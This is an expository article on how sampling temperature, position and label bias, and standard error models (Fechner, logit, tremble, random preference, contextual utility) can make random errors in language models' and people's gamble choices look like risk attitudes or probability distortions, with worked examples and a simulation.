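# Choice Noise, Sampling Temperature and Position Bias in Language Model Gamble Choices

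## Gambles, bets and how a language model picks an option

A gamble is an option that pays stated amounts of money with stated chances. Economists offer people choices between gambles to find out how much they value different outcomes and how much risk they will take. A bet is a gamble whose payoff depends on whether some proposition is true, and the terms on which people accept it indicate how probable they think the proposition is. Researchers now offer gambles and bets to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models' answers are inconsistent, and a model may accept a gamble once and refuse it the next time, or switch its choice when the order of the two options is reversed. Some of what looks like a taste for risk, or an odd opinion about probabilities, can come from the way the model produces its answer.

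A language model's attitude to risk matters in practice because people already delegate financial decisions to these systems. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) mention negotiating for clients, writing summaries that shape lending decisions, and advising households on saving and investing. No client can specify in advance how much risk is acceptable in every case, so the model's default attitude to risk decides the remaining cases. Researchers have to test whether that default is steady enough to count as a preference.

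### Expected value, utility and the certainty equivalent

Take a menu with two options:

- A: $10 for sure.
- B: a 5% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing.

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Option B has an expected value of 0.05 × $100 = $5, half of the $10 that option A pays. A chooser who cares only about expected value takes option A, and would switch to option B if the chance of winning rose above 10% or the prize rose above $200. Option B is a long-shot gamble, meaning it has a small chance of a large prize.

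People do not generally choose by expected value. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with the St. Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 if on the second, £8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds £1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, explained this by arguing that the value of money depends on who gets it, so an extra thousand ducats means more to a pauper than to a rich man. If the value of money grows with its logarithm, a person who owns £1,000 should pay at most £10.95 for the game.

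This value is now called utility, a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. Expected utility theory keeps the weighted sum but replaces each payoff with its utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most decision theorists today treat utility as a measure of preference and make no claim about pleasure. In its example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella, two utility functions can rank the outcomes identically (dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet) and still lead to opposite choices, so the sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter as well as their order. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change how the theory ranks the options.

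It is therefore harmless to set the utility of $0 to zero. Writing u for utility, the chooser prefers the gamble when

0.05 · u($100) > u($10),

that is, when $100 is worth more than twenty times as much as $10. Since it is only ten times as much money, utility has to grow a good deal faster than money for anyone to want option B.

The certainty equivalent expresses the same comparison in dollars. It is the sure amount that the chooser values exactly as much as the gamble. For option B, it is $5, the expected value, if utility is proportional to money, 25 cents if utility is the square root of the amount, and about $22 if utility is the square of the amount. A chooser is risk averse if the certainty equivalent is below the expected value, risk neutral if the two are equal, and risk seeking if it is above. The curvature of utility over money therefore represents the chooser's attitude to risk.

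In the running menu, choosing option B narrows down a person's risk attitude more than choosing the $10 does, which will matter a good deal once choices contain errors. Someone who takes the $10 has a certainty equivalent for option B below $10, which fits risk aversion, risk neutrality and even mild risk seeking. For example, with utility equal to money raised to the power 1.2, option B is worth about $8.24, which is more than its expected value but still less than $10. If choices are free of error, someone who takes option B must be strongly risk seeking.

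### Bets and credence

Now let option B pay $100 if it rains in Paris tomorrow. Nobody states a chance, so the chooser has to supply one. The probability that the chooser gives to a proposition is a credence, written q. Economists speak of choice under risk when the chooser knows the probabilities, or, as Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, adds, at least deems it suitable to act as if she did; they speak of choice under uncertainty when she does not. The chooser now prefers option B when

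q · u($100) > u($10).

The classical way to measure the credence q is to vary the price of a bet. If the most someone will pay for a bet that returns £1 if it wins is 30 pence, their credence is 30%. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to weighing, with a bet balanced against a sure amount as an unknown mass is balanced against standard kilograms. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Some of its prompts offer a choice between a sure amount G and a reward of G/p* if an event happens. The break-even credence is p*, so a chooser who values money in proportion to its amount should take the bet when q exceeds p*. In the running menu, p* is 10%. The researchers also ask the model for the probability directly, in a separate conversation that doesn't mention payoffs, and average five replies.

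The credence q and the utility u($100) enter the inequality only as a product. Suppose a chooser is exactly indifferent between $10 and the bet on rain. Their credence in rain is 10% if utility is proportional to money, about 32% if it is proportional to the square root of money, and 1% if it is proportional to the square. Choosers of these three kinds behave identically on this menu, so no number of repetitions will tell them apart. An experimenter who assumes the wrong utility will therefore infer the wrong credence, and assuming the wrong credence likewise leads to the wrong attitude to risk.

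*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rejects the betting definition of belief partly because taking a bet can change the belief. For example, someone confident that they will buy no bets today should still not bet that they won't, because buying that bet would make them wrong.

There are two usual ways to separate q from the utilities. One is to learn the utilities first, from gambles with stated chances, and then solve for q. The philosopher Frank Ramsey used this idea to define credence as a ratio of utilities; in the example, q = u($10)/u($100) when the agent is indifferent. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) contains the objection that this definition works only for agents who distinguish finely graded outcomes. An agent who recognises just two outcomes, good and bad, would have no measurable credences, which seems implausible. The other way is to offer the same prize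 on both sides, such as a choice between $100 if it rains and a 10% chance of $100. Then u($100) cancels, and the choice depends only on whether q is above or below 10%. This would work even for the agent who recognises only two outcomes.

Both remedies assume that $100 is worth as much on a rainy day as on a dry one. Drèze shows in a paper in the journal *Risks* that without this assumption, choices between bets determine only the products of probabilities and utility scales. He imagines a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores as a storm builds. Money may be worth more or less to the sailor after losing the mast than after a safe crossing, so a decision theorist who studies only the sailor's bets cannot separate how likely the sailor thinks that loss is from how much money would matter after it. Drèze's solution is to change the probabilities while keeping the utilities fixed,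 either through an action that affects the danger, such as taking on a volunteer crew, or through news about it, such as tomorrow's forecast.

A prior question is whether a language model has credences at all. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) take the view that a system has beliefs if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, including screening for kidney disease, and inferred one number per case as the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, this number predicted held-out answers with a concordance index (the share of comparisons that the prediction ranks correctly) of 0.8 to 0.95. Weaker models did much worse. It is therefore useful to describe the better models as having credences in these settings, whatever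 one thinks of their minds.

A model's bets can still conflict with the probabilities it states. Smolin and Wilder mention the case of a model that gives an event a 60% probability but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which a chooser with proportional utility should take at any credence above one third. They do not treat such a refusal as proof that there is no belief, since any single output may reflect the belief only noisily. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a sharper test of stated probabilities. If they are the beliefs that drive the choices, then once the stated probability is known, the model's action should give no further information about what will happen.

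### How a model answers "A or B"

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw number, the token score, for every token in its vocabulary. (Machine-learning papers call this number a "logit", a word that economists use for a model of choice.) A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

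Here sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the sampling temperature, which the person running the model can often set. The software then samples one token (draws it at random with these probabilities), adds it to the text and starts again. Temperatures below one concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and temperatures above one spread it out. By convention, a temperature of zero means that the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

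Buchanan and Foster use the procedure to get a choice from a single token. Their prompt describes two investment portfolios, asks for a reply of A or B only, and ends with the words "I choose Option", so that the next token is the decision. Suppose the model, given the running menu in the same format, assigns a score of 14 to the token "A" and 12 to the token "B". Only the difference of 2 affects the odds, which at a temperature of 1 are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of the sure $10. In a hundred fresh conversations, the model will take the long shot about 12 times. At a temperature of 2, the same scores would lead it to take the long shot about 27 times.

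Some probability also goes to tokens that are neither A nor B. Most models that Buchanan and Foster tested put nearly all of it on the two letters, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter elsewhere. Discarding the other replies does not distort the comparison, because the odds between A and B in the formula do not depend on any other token. For open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, researchers can read the two scores directly and need to ask only once, but for most closed models they have to ask many times and count the answers.

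Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested three open-weight models with and without reasoning. Without it, the model had to return only the letter of its choice, and with it, the model had to think step by step and finish with a sentence naming its choice. When a model reasons first, sampling acts on every token of the reasoning, so an early draw can change the direction of the argument. By the time the model reaches the final letter, the preceding text may have nearly determined the choice. For example, a passage that works out the $5 expected value is unlikely to end in option B. The frequency of A is therefore an average over all the arguments the model might have written, and it can't be calculated from a single pair of token scores.

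It is not obvious whether a model's immediate answer or its answer after reasoning should count as its preference. Buchanan and Foster liken the one-token reply to the fast, associative thinking that psychologists call System 1. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs shift appreciably as it reasons, so a credence inferred from immediate answers may differ from the one the model acts on after reasoning at length.

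### What can pass for a risk attitude

Choice noise is variation in choices when the options stay the same. In the running example, a chooser who should always take the $10 can only make a mistake by taking the long shot, so random error looks like risk seeking. When the gamble is clearly the better option, random error means sometimes turning it down, which looks like risk aversion.

Sampling temperature is a source of noise that the experimenter controls. Raising it makes a model that leans towards the $10 choose the long shot more often, which can look like a greater liking for risk. Lowering it can make a model with only a slight lean choose the same option every time, which can look like a firm dislike of risk.

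Order and labels work differently, because they shift choices in one direction. If the sure amount always comes first and is labelled A, a model that favours the first option (position bias) or the letter A (label bias) will seem to dislike risk. If the gamble has that place and label instead, the same model will seem to like risk. Researchers can check for this by presenting the mirrored menu, which has the same two options with their places swapped. Foster found that when models reason before choosing, listing order matters mainly where the payoffs leave them indifferent.

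Choice noise, sampling temperature and position bias can each distort the credence inferred from a model's bets. A model that takes the bet on rain by mistake, or because the bet was listed first, appears to assign rain a probability above 10%.

The literature has no common notation, and the Greek letters are the most confusing part. In Buchanan and Foster, α is the advantage of the first position and β is the strength of risk aversion. In Smolin and Wilder, α is the intercept and β is the slope of a curve that links belief to choice. In Foster, α is the effect of a prompt's wording and order, and β is the response to a prize. The table uses one symbol for each quantity.

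| Symbol | Meaning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| q | credence, the probability the chooser gives to a proposition | z in Smolin and Wilder |
| u | utility of an outcome | V in Buchanan and Foster, who write u for token scores |
| s | token score | "logit" in most machine-learning papers |
| τ | sampling temperature | T in Foster; in Smolin and Wilder τ is the credence at which a model should switch |
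| κ | scale, the number of token-score units that one unit of utility is worth; choices reveal only κ/τ | the same in Buchanan and Foster |
| a | premium for an option's place on the menu, in token-score units | α in Buchanan and Foster |
| ω | tremble, a fixed chance that the chooser picks at random whatever the options are | |

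## Theory: error models that turn utility differences into choice frequencies

Expected utility theory predicts that a chooser who meets the same menu twice will pick the same option both times. To account for choices that vary, economists add an error model, a rule that turns the utilities of two options into the probability of choosing each. Four such rules are in common use, and they are easiest to tell apart by how often they let the chooser take a plainly worse option.

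### Four error models

The Fechner model takes its name from Gustav Fechner, who studied perception in the nineteenth century. Hey and Orme made it popular among economists in 1994, according to Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk*. The chooser perceives the expected utilities U(A) and U(B) with a random error in each, and takes whichever option looks better at that moment. If the errors follow the normal distribution, the chance of choosing A is

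P(A) = Φ((U(A) − U(B))/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ, the size of the noise, is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. In the running menu, option A is $10 for sure and option B is a 5% chance of $100, so the utility gap is 5 for a chooser whose utility is proportional to money. If σ is also 5, the chooser takes the sure $10 about 84% of the time. With the same σ and a gap of 10, the chooser would take it about 98% of the time. The frequency approaches 100% as the gap grows but never reaches it.

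The logit model replaces the normal distribution with the logistic one:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))/σ))

The psychologist Duncan Luce published a model of this form in 1959. In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden gave it its modern interpretation, in which each option's utility includes an independent random term from the Gumbel (type I extreme value) distribution. The difference between two such terms is logistic. In this formula σ is a scale parameter, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.8σ. When the two models have the same standard deviation, the logit model predicts 86% for the running menu and the normal model predicts 84%, so the choice between them rarely matters.

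McFadden's random term need not be a mistake. Drichoutis and Lusk explain that it can stand for something the chooser knows and the analyst doesn't, such as a reason to want cash today. The formula is the same under both interpretations, so choice data cannot show which is right. Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax formula is exactly this kind of random utility model, with token scores in place of utilities.

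In the tremble model, which Harless and Camerer used in 1994, the chooser knows which option is better but sometimes picks at random. If ω is the chance of a tremble, the chooser takes the better option with probability 1 − ω/2, because half of the random picks land on it. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the utility gap. With ω at 10%, the chooser in the running menu takes the sure amount 95% of the time, whether that amount is $10 or $60. Researchers often combine the tremble with another model, so that P(A) becomes (1 − ω)F + ω/2, where F is the probability of choosing A under that model.

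Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed the random preference model in 1963, and Loomes and Sugden developed it in the 1990s. For each choice, the chooser draws one utility function from a collection and applies it without error, so P(A) is the share of the collection that ranks A above B. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, compare the functions to states of mind, some bolder and some more cautious. Suppose each function is money raised to some power. Option B beats the sure $10 only if the power exceeds 1.30, so the chance of taking the $10 is the chance of drawing a power below 1.30.

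Loomes and colleagues use a menu of two gambles to show how much these models' predictions differ. The first pays €20 or nothing with even chances, and the second pays €20 or 5 cents with even chances. The second is better whatever the chooser's attitude to risk, a relation that economists call dominance. For a Fechner chooser whose utility equals money, the gambles differ in expected utility by only 2.5 cents, so if σ is €5, the chooser takes the worse gamble almost half the time. A random-preference chooser never takes it, because every utility function that rises with money ranks it lower. In the tremble model, the chooser takes it with probability ω/2, the same as on any other menu.

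People behave more like the last two models here. In an experiment by Loomes and Sugden that the paper describes, 92 people made the same 45 choices twice. On the 40 menus without a dominated option, they changed their minds in 18.4% of cases. On the other five, they took the dominated option 13 times in 920. The Fechner model doesn't explain this drop in noise, since expected values were mostly closer together on those five menus. Random preference alone cannot explain even the 13 cases, but adding a tremble with ω at about 3% would. Loomes and colleagues grant that the Fechner model's dominance problem would be repaired if people spotted and discarded dominated options before weighing anything.

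### Choices reveal utility only in units of noise

In the Fechner and logit models, the chance of choosing A depends on the utilities only through the ratio (U(A) − U(B))/σ. Multiplying every utility and σ by ten leaves that chance unchanged, so a chooser with strong preferences and a lot of noise can have the same choice probabilities as one with weak preferences and little noise. For a language model, the corresponding ratio is κ/τ, the scale divided by the sampling temperature.

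It follows that a noise size means nothing until someone has fixed the unit of utility. Economists who study gambles often use the function

u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

with the logarithm of x taking its place when ρ is 1. The risk parameter ρ is zero for a risk-neutral chooser, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for a risk-seeking one. Consider a menu with two gambles:

- S: even chances of $60 or $40.
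- R: even chances of $100 or $10.

Gamble R has the higher expected value, $55 against $50, but is much riskier. Without errors, anyone with ρ above about 0.23 would take S. With logit noise of size 1 and ρ = 0.5, the chance of taking S is 0.71. Writing the same payoffs in cents doesn't change the chooser's ranking of any two gambles, but it makes the utilities ten times as large, and the predicted chance of taking S rises to 0.9999.

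Researchers can also change the unit of utility without noticing. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, points out that some leave out the divisor 1 − ρ. This is harmless in a theory without errors, but in a logit model it makes the amount of noise depend on each person's ρ. In the example, leaving out the divisor halves the utilities and lowers the chance of taking S from 0.71 to 0.61.

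A researcher therefore cannot infer a risk attitude from a single choice frequency. Someone who takes S 61% of the time might have ρ = 1 and noise of size 1, ρ = 0.5 and noise of about 2.07, or ρ = 2 and noise of about 0.078. A second menu, such as $30 for sure against R, can separate these possibilities. The chooser with ρ = 1 would take the $30 about 49% of the time, the one with ρ = 0.5 about 26%, and the one with ρ = 2 about 57%.

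This works only if the noise has the same size on both menus. If the noise can differ between menus, any ρ between about 0.23 and 1.08 fits a chooser who takes S 61% of the time and the $30 49% of the time. The two frequencies then show only that the chooser prefers S to R and R to $30.

In Holt and Laury's (2002) version of the logit model, the odds depend on the ratio of the two utilities instead of their difference, so multiplying all utilities by a constant has no effect. Adding a constant does change the odds, although it is just as harmless in the underlying theory. The utilities must also be positive, which they are not when ρ is above 1.

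### A more risk-averse chooser can look less cautious

One would expect a person with a higher ρ to take S more often. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, proved that in Fechner and logit models the opposite happens once ρ is high enough. (The *Journal of Political Economy* published the article in 2018.) For S and R with logit noise of size 1, the calculation gives these results:

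| ρ | U(S) − U(R) | Chance of taking S | Certainty equivalent of S | Certainty equivalent of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.908 | 0.71 | $49.49 | $43.31 |
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.61 | $48.99 | $31.62 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.51 | $48.00 | $18.18 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.50 | $45.47 | $11.89 |

At ρ = 5, the chooser values S at almost four times as much money as R, but the logit model predicts that it will choose each about half the time.

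The cause is the shape of the utility function. For amounts above $1, x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) shrinks towards zero as ρ grows, so the utility difference between any two gambles shrinks too, and noise of a fixed size has more influence on the choice. Whatever continuous distribution the errors have, the chance of taking the riskier option depends only on the utility difference and increases with it. If that difference is negative at some level of risk aversion and returns to zero as risk aversion grows without limit, it must rise somewhere in between, and so must the chance of taking the riskier option. The result covers every pair in which less risk-averse people prefer one gamble and more risk-averse people prefer the other. It also holds for the other standard utility function, whose risk aversion does not depend on wealth.

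Apesteguia and Ballester illustrate this with a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. Without errors, a chooser with ρ above 0.19 prefers the $5. In the logit model, the chance of taking the gamble falls as ρ increases to 0.75, then rises. Many people in experiments have a ρ around that level. Larger payoffs make the problem worse because they move the turning point down towards the value of ρ at which the chooser is indifferent.

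The same choice frequency can fit two different risk attitudes. With noise of size 1, a chooser takes S 61% of the time both at ρ = 1 and at ρ of about 0.29. At that noise level, no value of ρ produces a frequency above 71% on this menu, so the model can fit someone who takes S nine times out of ten only with smaller noise.

To test whether this matters in practice, Apesteguia and Ballester fitted a logit model and a random preference model, each with a tremble, to the choices of 253 Danish adults. The average ρ was 0.66 in the logit model and 0.75 in the random preference model. Among the most risk-averse fifth, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The logit model's estimated noise fell by a factor of about 85 from the full sample to the most risk-averse 30%, while the random preference model's hardly changed. With each model's noise fixed at its full-sample value, the estimates for the most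 risk-averse fifth were 0.71 in the logit model and 1.92 in the random preference model. Nobody knows these people's true ρ, so we cannot tell from this comparison how wrong the logit model is. But the estimates differ in the direction the theory predicts, and the difference becomes very large when people with different risk attitudes are assigned the same noise size.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, found the same pattern when they reanalyzed the Danish data. The logit estimates of ρ fell in a narrow range under a common noise size, but mostly agreed with those of other models when each person had a separate noise size. A researcher can therefore keep the logit model by estimating this one extra number per person, given enough choices from each.

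### Contextual utility

Wilcox's remedy is to measure the utility gap against the range of utilities on the menu. In the model that he calls contextual utility,

P(A) = F( (U(A) − U(B)) / (σ · [u(best) − u(worst)]) )

where F is the normal or logistic distribution, and best and worst are the largest and smallest amounts that either option can pay. He took the idea from experiments on hearing, in which people confused the same tones more often when the whole set of tones covered a wider range. The noise in judging a gamble, he supposed, likewise grows with the range of what is on offer.

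An example with three amounts shows why this works. The chooser can take $55 for sure or gamble R, which pays $100 or $10 with even chances and so has the same expected value. Dividing by the range rescales utility so that $10 is worth 0 and $100 is worth 1. Let v be the utility of $55 on this scale. The gamble is worth ½, so the utility gap is v − ½. A theorem by John Pratt (1964) implies that v rises with risk aversion, so the chance of taking the $55 rises too. The value of v is 0.5 for a risk-neutral chooser, 0.62 at ρ = 0.5, 0.74 at ρ = 1 and 0.91 at ρ = 2. Wilcox extended this argument to every pair of gambles over the same three amounts in which one is a riskier version of the other with the same expected value.

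That proof does not cover the menu of S and R, because the menu has four amounts and unequal expected values. Contextual utility still makes more risk-averse choosers more likely to take S. With σ = 1 the chance of taking S is about 0.52 at ρ = 0.5, 0.55 at ρ = 1, 0.59 at ρ = 2 and 0.62 at ρ = 5. These chances are close to one half because noise of size 1 is now as large as the menu's entire utility range. With σ = 0.1 they rise to 0.66, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.99. However risk averse the chooser is, the rescaled gap between S and R stays close to one half or below it, so the chance never reaches 1 and only less noise can make the safe choice nearly certain.

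A drawback is that the scale now depends on the menu. Suppose someone adds to both options the same one-in-a-million chance of winning $10,000. This barely changes the difference in value between them, but for a chooser with utility proportional to money it makes the range 111 times as wide, and the predicted choice is close to a coin toss. So remote a prize seems unlikely to confuse anyone that much. Wilcox also notes that his model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity only among menus with the same range. Under this rule, if a chooser usually takes A over B and B over C, the chance of taking A over C must be at least as high as the higher of the other two chances. He counts the failure in the model's favour, because people are known to break such rules.

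He had first tried a less drastic solution, in which noise depends on the person but not on the menu. In an experiment by John Hey, 53 people made 500 choices each, and the more risk-averse people had much less estimated noise on the usual utility scale. This relation was regular enough to order them correctly by risk aversion on every menu Hey used, with prizes up to £150. It would fail on a new menu of £100, £150 and £200, as any such fixed relation does once the smallest prize is large enough.

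Contextual utility can also fail when a pair of gambles has more than three possible payoffs. Apesteguia and Ballester give a pair with five, from $0 to $100. The safer gamble pays $50 with a 90% chance, and the riskier one mostly pays $10 or $90. As ρ rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the utility gap divided by the utility range falls from about 0.093 to 0.076, so the more risk-averse chooser takes the safer gamble less often.

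### Random preference, risk premiums and linear utility

The random preference model avoids this problem because the noise acts on ρ itself. Raising a person's average ρ shifts the collection of utility functions towards caution, so the share that favours the safer option can only grow. For S and R, the chance of taking S is the chance of drawing a ρ above 0.23. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the model gets the order right for every pair that risk aversion can order. In practice the model needs a tremble, because without one a dominated choice has a probability of zero, and no collection of utility functions could fit data containing even one. Their tremble reverses the choice instead of randomising it, so their figure of 5% for the Danish sample corresponds to an ω of about 10%.

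Keffert and Schweizer think the demand for a perfect ordering was too strict. For example, one gamble might pay $10 or $100 with even chances, and a riskier one might replace the $100 with an even chance of $80 or $120. A moderately risk-averse person prefers the first. Someone who cares almost only about the worst outcome is nearly indifferent, because it is $10 in both. Their choices can reasonably be close to random, so the pair is a poor test of extreme risk aversion.

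They propose to require the right order only where the strength of the preference, measured in money, grows with risk aversion. This strength is a risk premium, such as the amount that could be taken from the safer option before the chooser stopped preferring it. For S and R that amount is about $6 at ρ = 0.5, $17 at ρ = 1, $27 at ρ = 2 and $30 at ρ = 5. Because the premium keeps growing, the logit model's roughly even split between S and R at ρ = 5 is a defect even by the relaxed standard. Adding the noise to the premium instead of the utility removes this defect and makes σ an amount of money, which is easier to interpret.

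A similar method adds the noise to the certainty equivalents. This works whenever one option is a sure amount, as on the running menu, because risk aversion lowers the value of the gamble but doesn't change the value of the sure amount. It can fail with two gambles. For example, the certainty equivalents of S and R differ by $33.58 at ρ = 5 but only by $32.28 at ρ = 10. Keffert and Schweizer show that the method is safe in general only for the utility function whose risk aversion does not depend on wealth.

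The table gives the chance of taking S under each approach, with logistic noise in every case. The noise sizes are in different units, so only the trend along each row is meaningful.

| Where the noise acts | Size of the noise | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility difference | 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Utility difference divided by menu range | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
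| The risk parameter ρ | 1 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Risk premium | $10 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Another solution is to keep the logit model and choose a utility in which the risk parameter enters linearly, usually the expected payoff minus b times the variance, where b expresses risk aversion. S has a variance of 100 and R has one of 2,025, so S's utility minus R's is 1,925b − 5, which increases with b. Buchanan and Foster imposed this kind of linearity on the utility they fitted to language models, citing the result by Apesteguia and Ballester as their reason. The drawback is that this utility can favor an option that never pays more than the alternative and sometimes pays less. With b above about 0.012, it ranks $10 for sure above a gamble that pays $100 with 5% probability and $10 otherwise.

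The choice of error model affects estimates of risk attitude to varying degrees. Drichoutis and Lusk gave 100 Greek students two sets of ten choices between gambles, excluded 16 who failed a comprehension check, and fitted different error models to the remaining students' choices. Under expected utility, ρ was about 0.68 with Fechner noise and 0.58 with the contextual correction, both of which indicate clear risk aversion. When the models also allowed for distorted probabilities, or combined two theories, the estimates ranged from −0.63 to 0.69. Estimates are most sensitive to the error model when other flexible parts of the model can explain the same choices.

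Buchanan and Foster don't need to guess the distribution of the sampling error, because it follows from the softmax formula. But they must assume that the scale κ is the same for every prompt. Under contextual utility, κ would instead fall as the range of payoffs widens. The two assumptions fit the choices equally well when all menus have the same best and worst payoffs, so testing them requires menus with different payoff ranges.

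## Simulation: how random errors come to look like a risk attitude

We can't directly observe a real person's attitude to risk, so it is hard to check how much errors have distorted an estimate of it. We can instead simulate a chooser with a known attitude, add errors, and see what an experimenter would conclude. Our simulated chooser is exactly risk neutral but trembles with ω = 0.2, meaning it picks at random one time in five. It chooses between a 5% chance of $100 and each of 20 sure amounts, from $2.50 to $97.50 in steps of $5. Economists call this series of menus a price list.

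The gamble is worth $5 to the chooser. Without errors, the chooser would take it over the $2.50 and refuse it on the other 19 rows. With trembles, the chance of taking it is 90% on the $2.50 row and 10% on each of the others, so the chooser takes it 2.8 times on average. The rows are $5 apart, so an experimenter who counts gamble choices would estimate the certainty equivalent as 2.8 × $5 = $14, almost three times the expected value. The same procedure gives $50 for a 50% chance of $100 and $86 for a 95% chance.

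To turn these amounts into a risk attitude, the experimenter might assume that utility is money raised to a power r, where r = 1 − ρ. A risk-neutral chooser has an r of 1, and a risk-averse one has a lower r. The certainty equivalent of a chance p of $100 is then $100 × p^(1/r). A value of $14 for the 5% chance implies an r of about 1.52, which is clear risk seeking. A value of $86 for the 95% chance implies an r of about 0.34, which is strong risk aversion.

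### Trembles pull the estimate to the middle of the list

Suppose a list has n rows, and k of them offer less than the gamble is worth. The chooser takes the gamble with probability 1 − ω/2 on those k rows and ω/2 on the rest, so the expected number of gamble choices is

k(1 − ω/2) + (n − k)ω/2 = (1 − ω)k + ω · n/2

Multiplying by the distance between rows gives

estimate = (1 − ω) × true value + ω × middle of the list

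The middle of this list is $50, so the estimate for the 5% chance is 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $50 = $14. Trembles raise the apparent value of any gamble worth less than $50 and lower that of any gamble worth more.

Because of the second term, the count averages at least $10 when ω = 0.2, however little the chooser likes the gamble. Someone whose utility is the square root of money values the 5% chance at 25 cents and should refuse it on every row, yet their count averages $10, twice the expected value. Once ω is above 0.1, everyone looks risk seeking on this gamble.

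The effect does not depend on the tremble model. A risk-neutral chooser with logit noise of size $10 gives similar results:

| Chance of $100 | True certainty equivalent | Counted, with trembles | Counted, with logit noise | Fitted r, with trembles | Fitted r, with logit noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $9.72 | 1.52 | 1.29 |
| 50% | $50 | $50 | $50 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | $95 | $86 | $90.28 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

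Logit errors are symmetric around the point of indifference, but the list's rows are not. For the 5% chance, the chooser can wrongly refuse the gamble on one row and wrongly take it on 19.

No single r fits both the first and last rows of the table, so an experimenter may conclude that the chooser misjudges probabilities. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, allows for this by replacing each probability with a decision weight. Its usual version gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, a pattern known as the inverse S. The trembling chooser fits this pattern, with a weight of 14% on a 5% chance and 86% on a 95% chance.

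The pattern reverses when the list varies the chance instead of the sure amount. If the same trembling chooser compares $5 for sure with a 2.5% chance of $100, then a 7.5% chance and so on, the switch should come at 5%, but counting the choices puts it at 14%. Needing a 14% chance of $100 to give up $5 looks risk averse, with r at about 0.66. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) contains a model with the same reversal, although its errors come from the difficulty of comparing a gamble with a sure amount. In that model, lists of sure amounts produce the inverse S and lists of probabilities produce its opposite. A real distortion of probabilities should appear in the same direction on both lists, so running both helps check whether a distortion is real.

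Vieider (2016), in *Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion*, works out a more extreme case, in which people switch options at a random row. Both of his lists vary the chance of winning 450 in steps of ten percentage points up to 100%. The alternative is a sure 150 on one list and even chances of 450 or 150 on the other. Risk-neutral people would switch at a chance of one third on the first list and two thirds on the second. Random switching gives an average switching point of 55% on both, so the same people look risk averse on the first list and risk seeking on the second. Earlier researchers had attributed such a difference to a special preference for certainty. If only a fraction ν of people switch at random, the average utility estimated from the lists is (1 − ν) times the true utility plus ν times the utility implied by random switching, as with trembles.

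### Response noise and preference noise

With either kind of error, the chooser takes the 5% gamble over $2.50 more than half the time and over $7.50 less than half the time. These majority choices correctly place the gamble's value between the two amounts, even though the counts in the table are wrong. This may seem to justify looking only at which option the chooser picks more often.

*Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) shows that this can fail when choices contain both response noise and preference noise. Response noise is error added after the chooser has worked out the utilities, as in the Fechner, logit and tremble models. Preference noise is variation in the utility function itself, as in the random preference model. Bhatia and Loomes argue that people have both, partly because neither alone fits how rarely people choose dominated options.

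Bhatia and Loomes's first example is a choice between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Utility is money raised to the power r, and for each choice the chooser draws r uniformly at random between 0.4 and 1.4. The average r is 0.9, so the chooser is slightly risk averse on average, and 60% of the draws favour the $5. The chooser then compares the two utilities with logit noise of size 1. They calculate that this chooser takes the gamble 53% of the time, though integrating their formula directly gives nearer 52%. An experimenter who judged by the majority of choices would conclude that the chooser is risk seeking.

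Neither source of error does this by itself. With r fixed at 0.9, logit noise leads the chooser to take the gamble 43% of the time, and preference noise without logit noise gives 40%. The combination matters because utility differences grow with r. When the chooser draws a low r, the sure $5 is better by at most about 0.65 units of utility, and noise of size 1 often overturns that lead. At r = 1.4 the gamble is better by about 3 units, and noise rarely overturns that. Draws that favor the sure $5 are more common, but noise overturns them more often than draws that favor the gamble. For any average r between 0.87 and 1, the chooser takes the gamble more than half the time, although its average attitude is risk averse.

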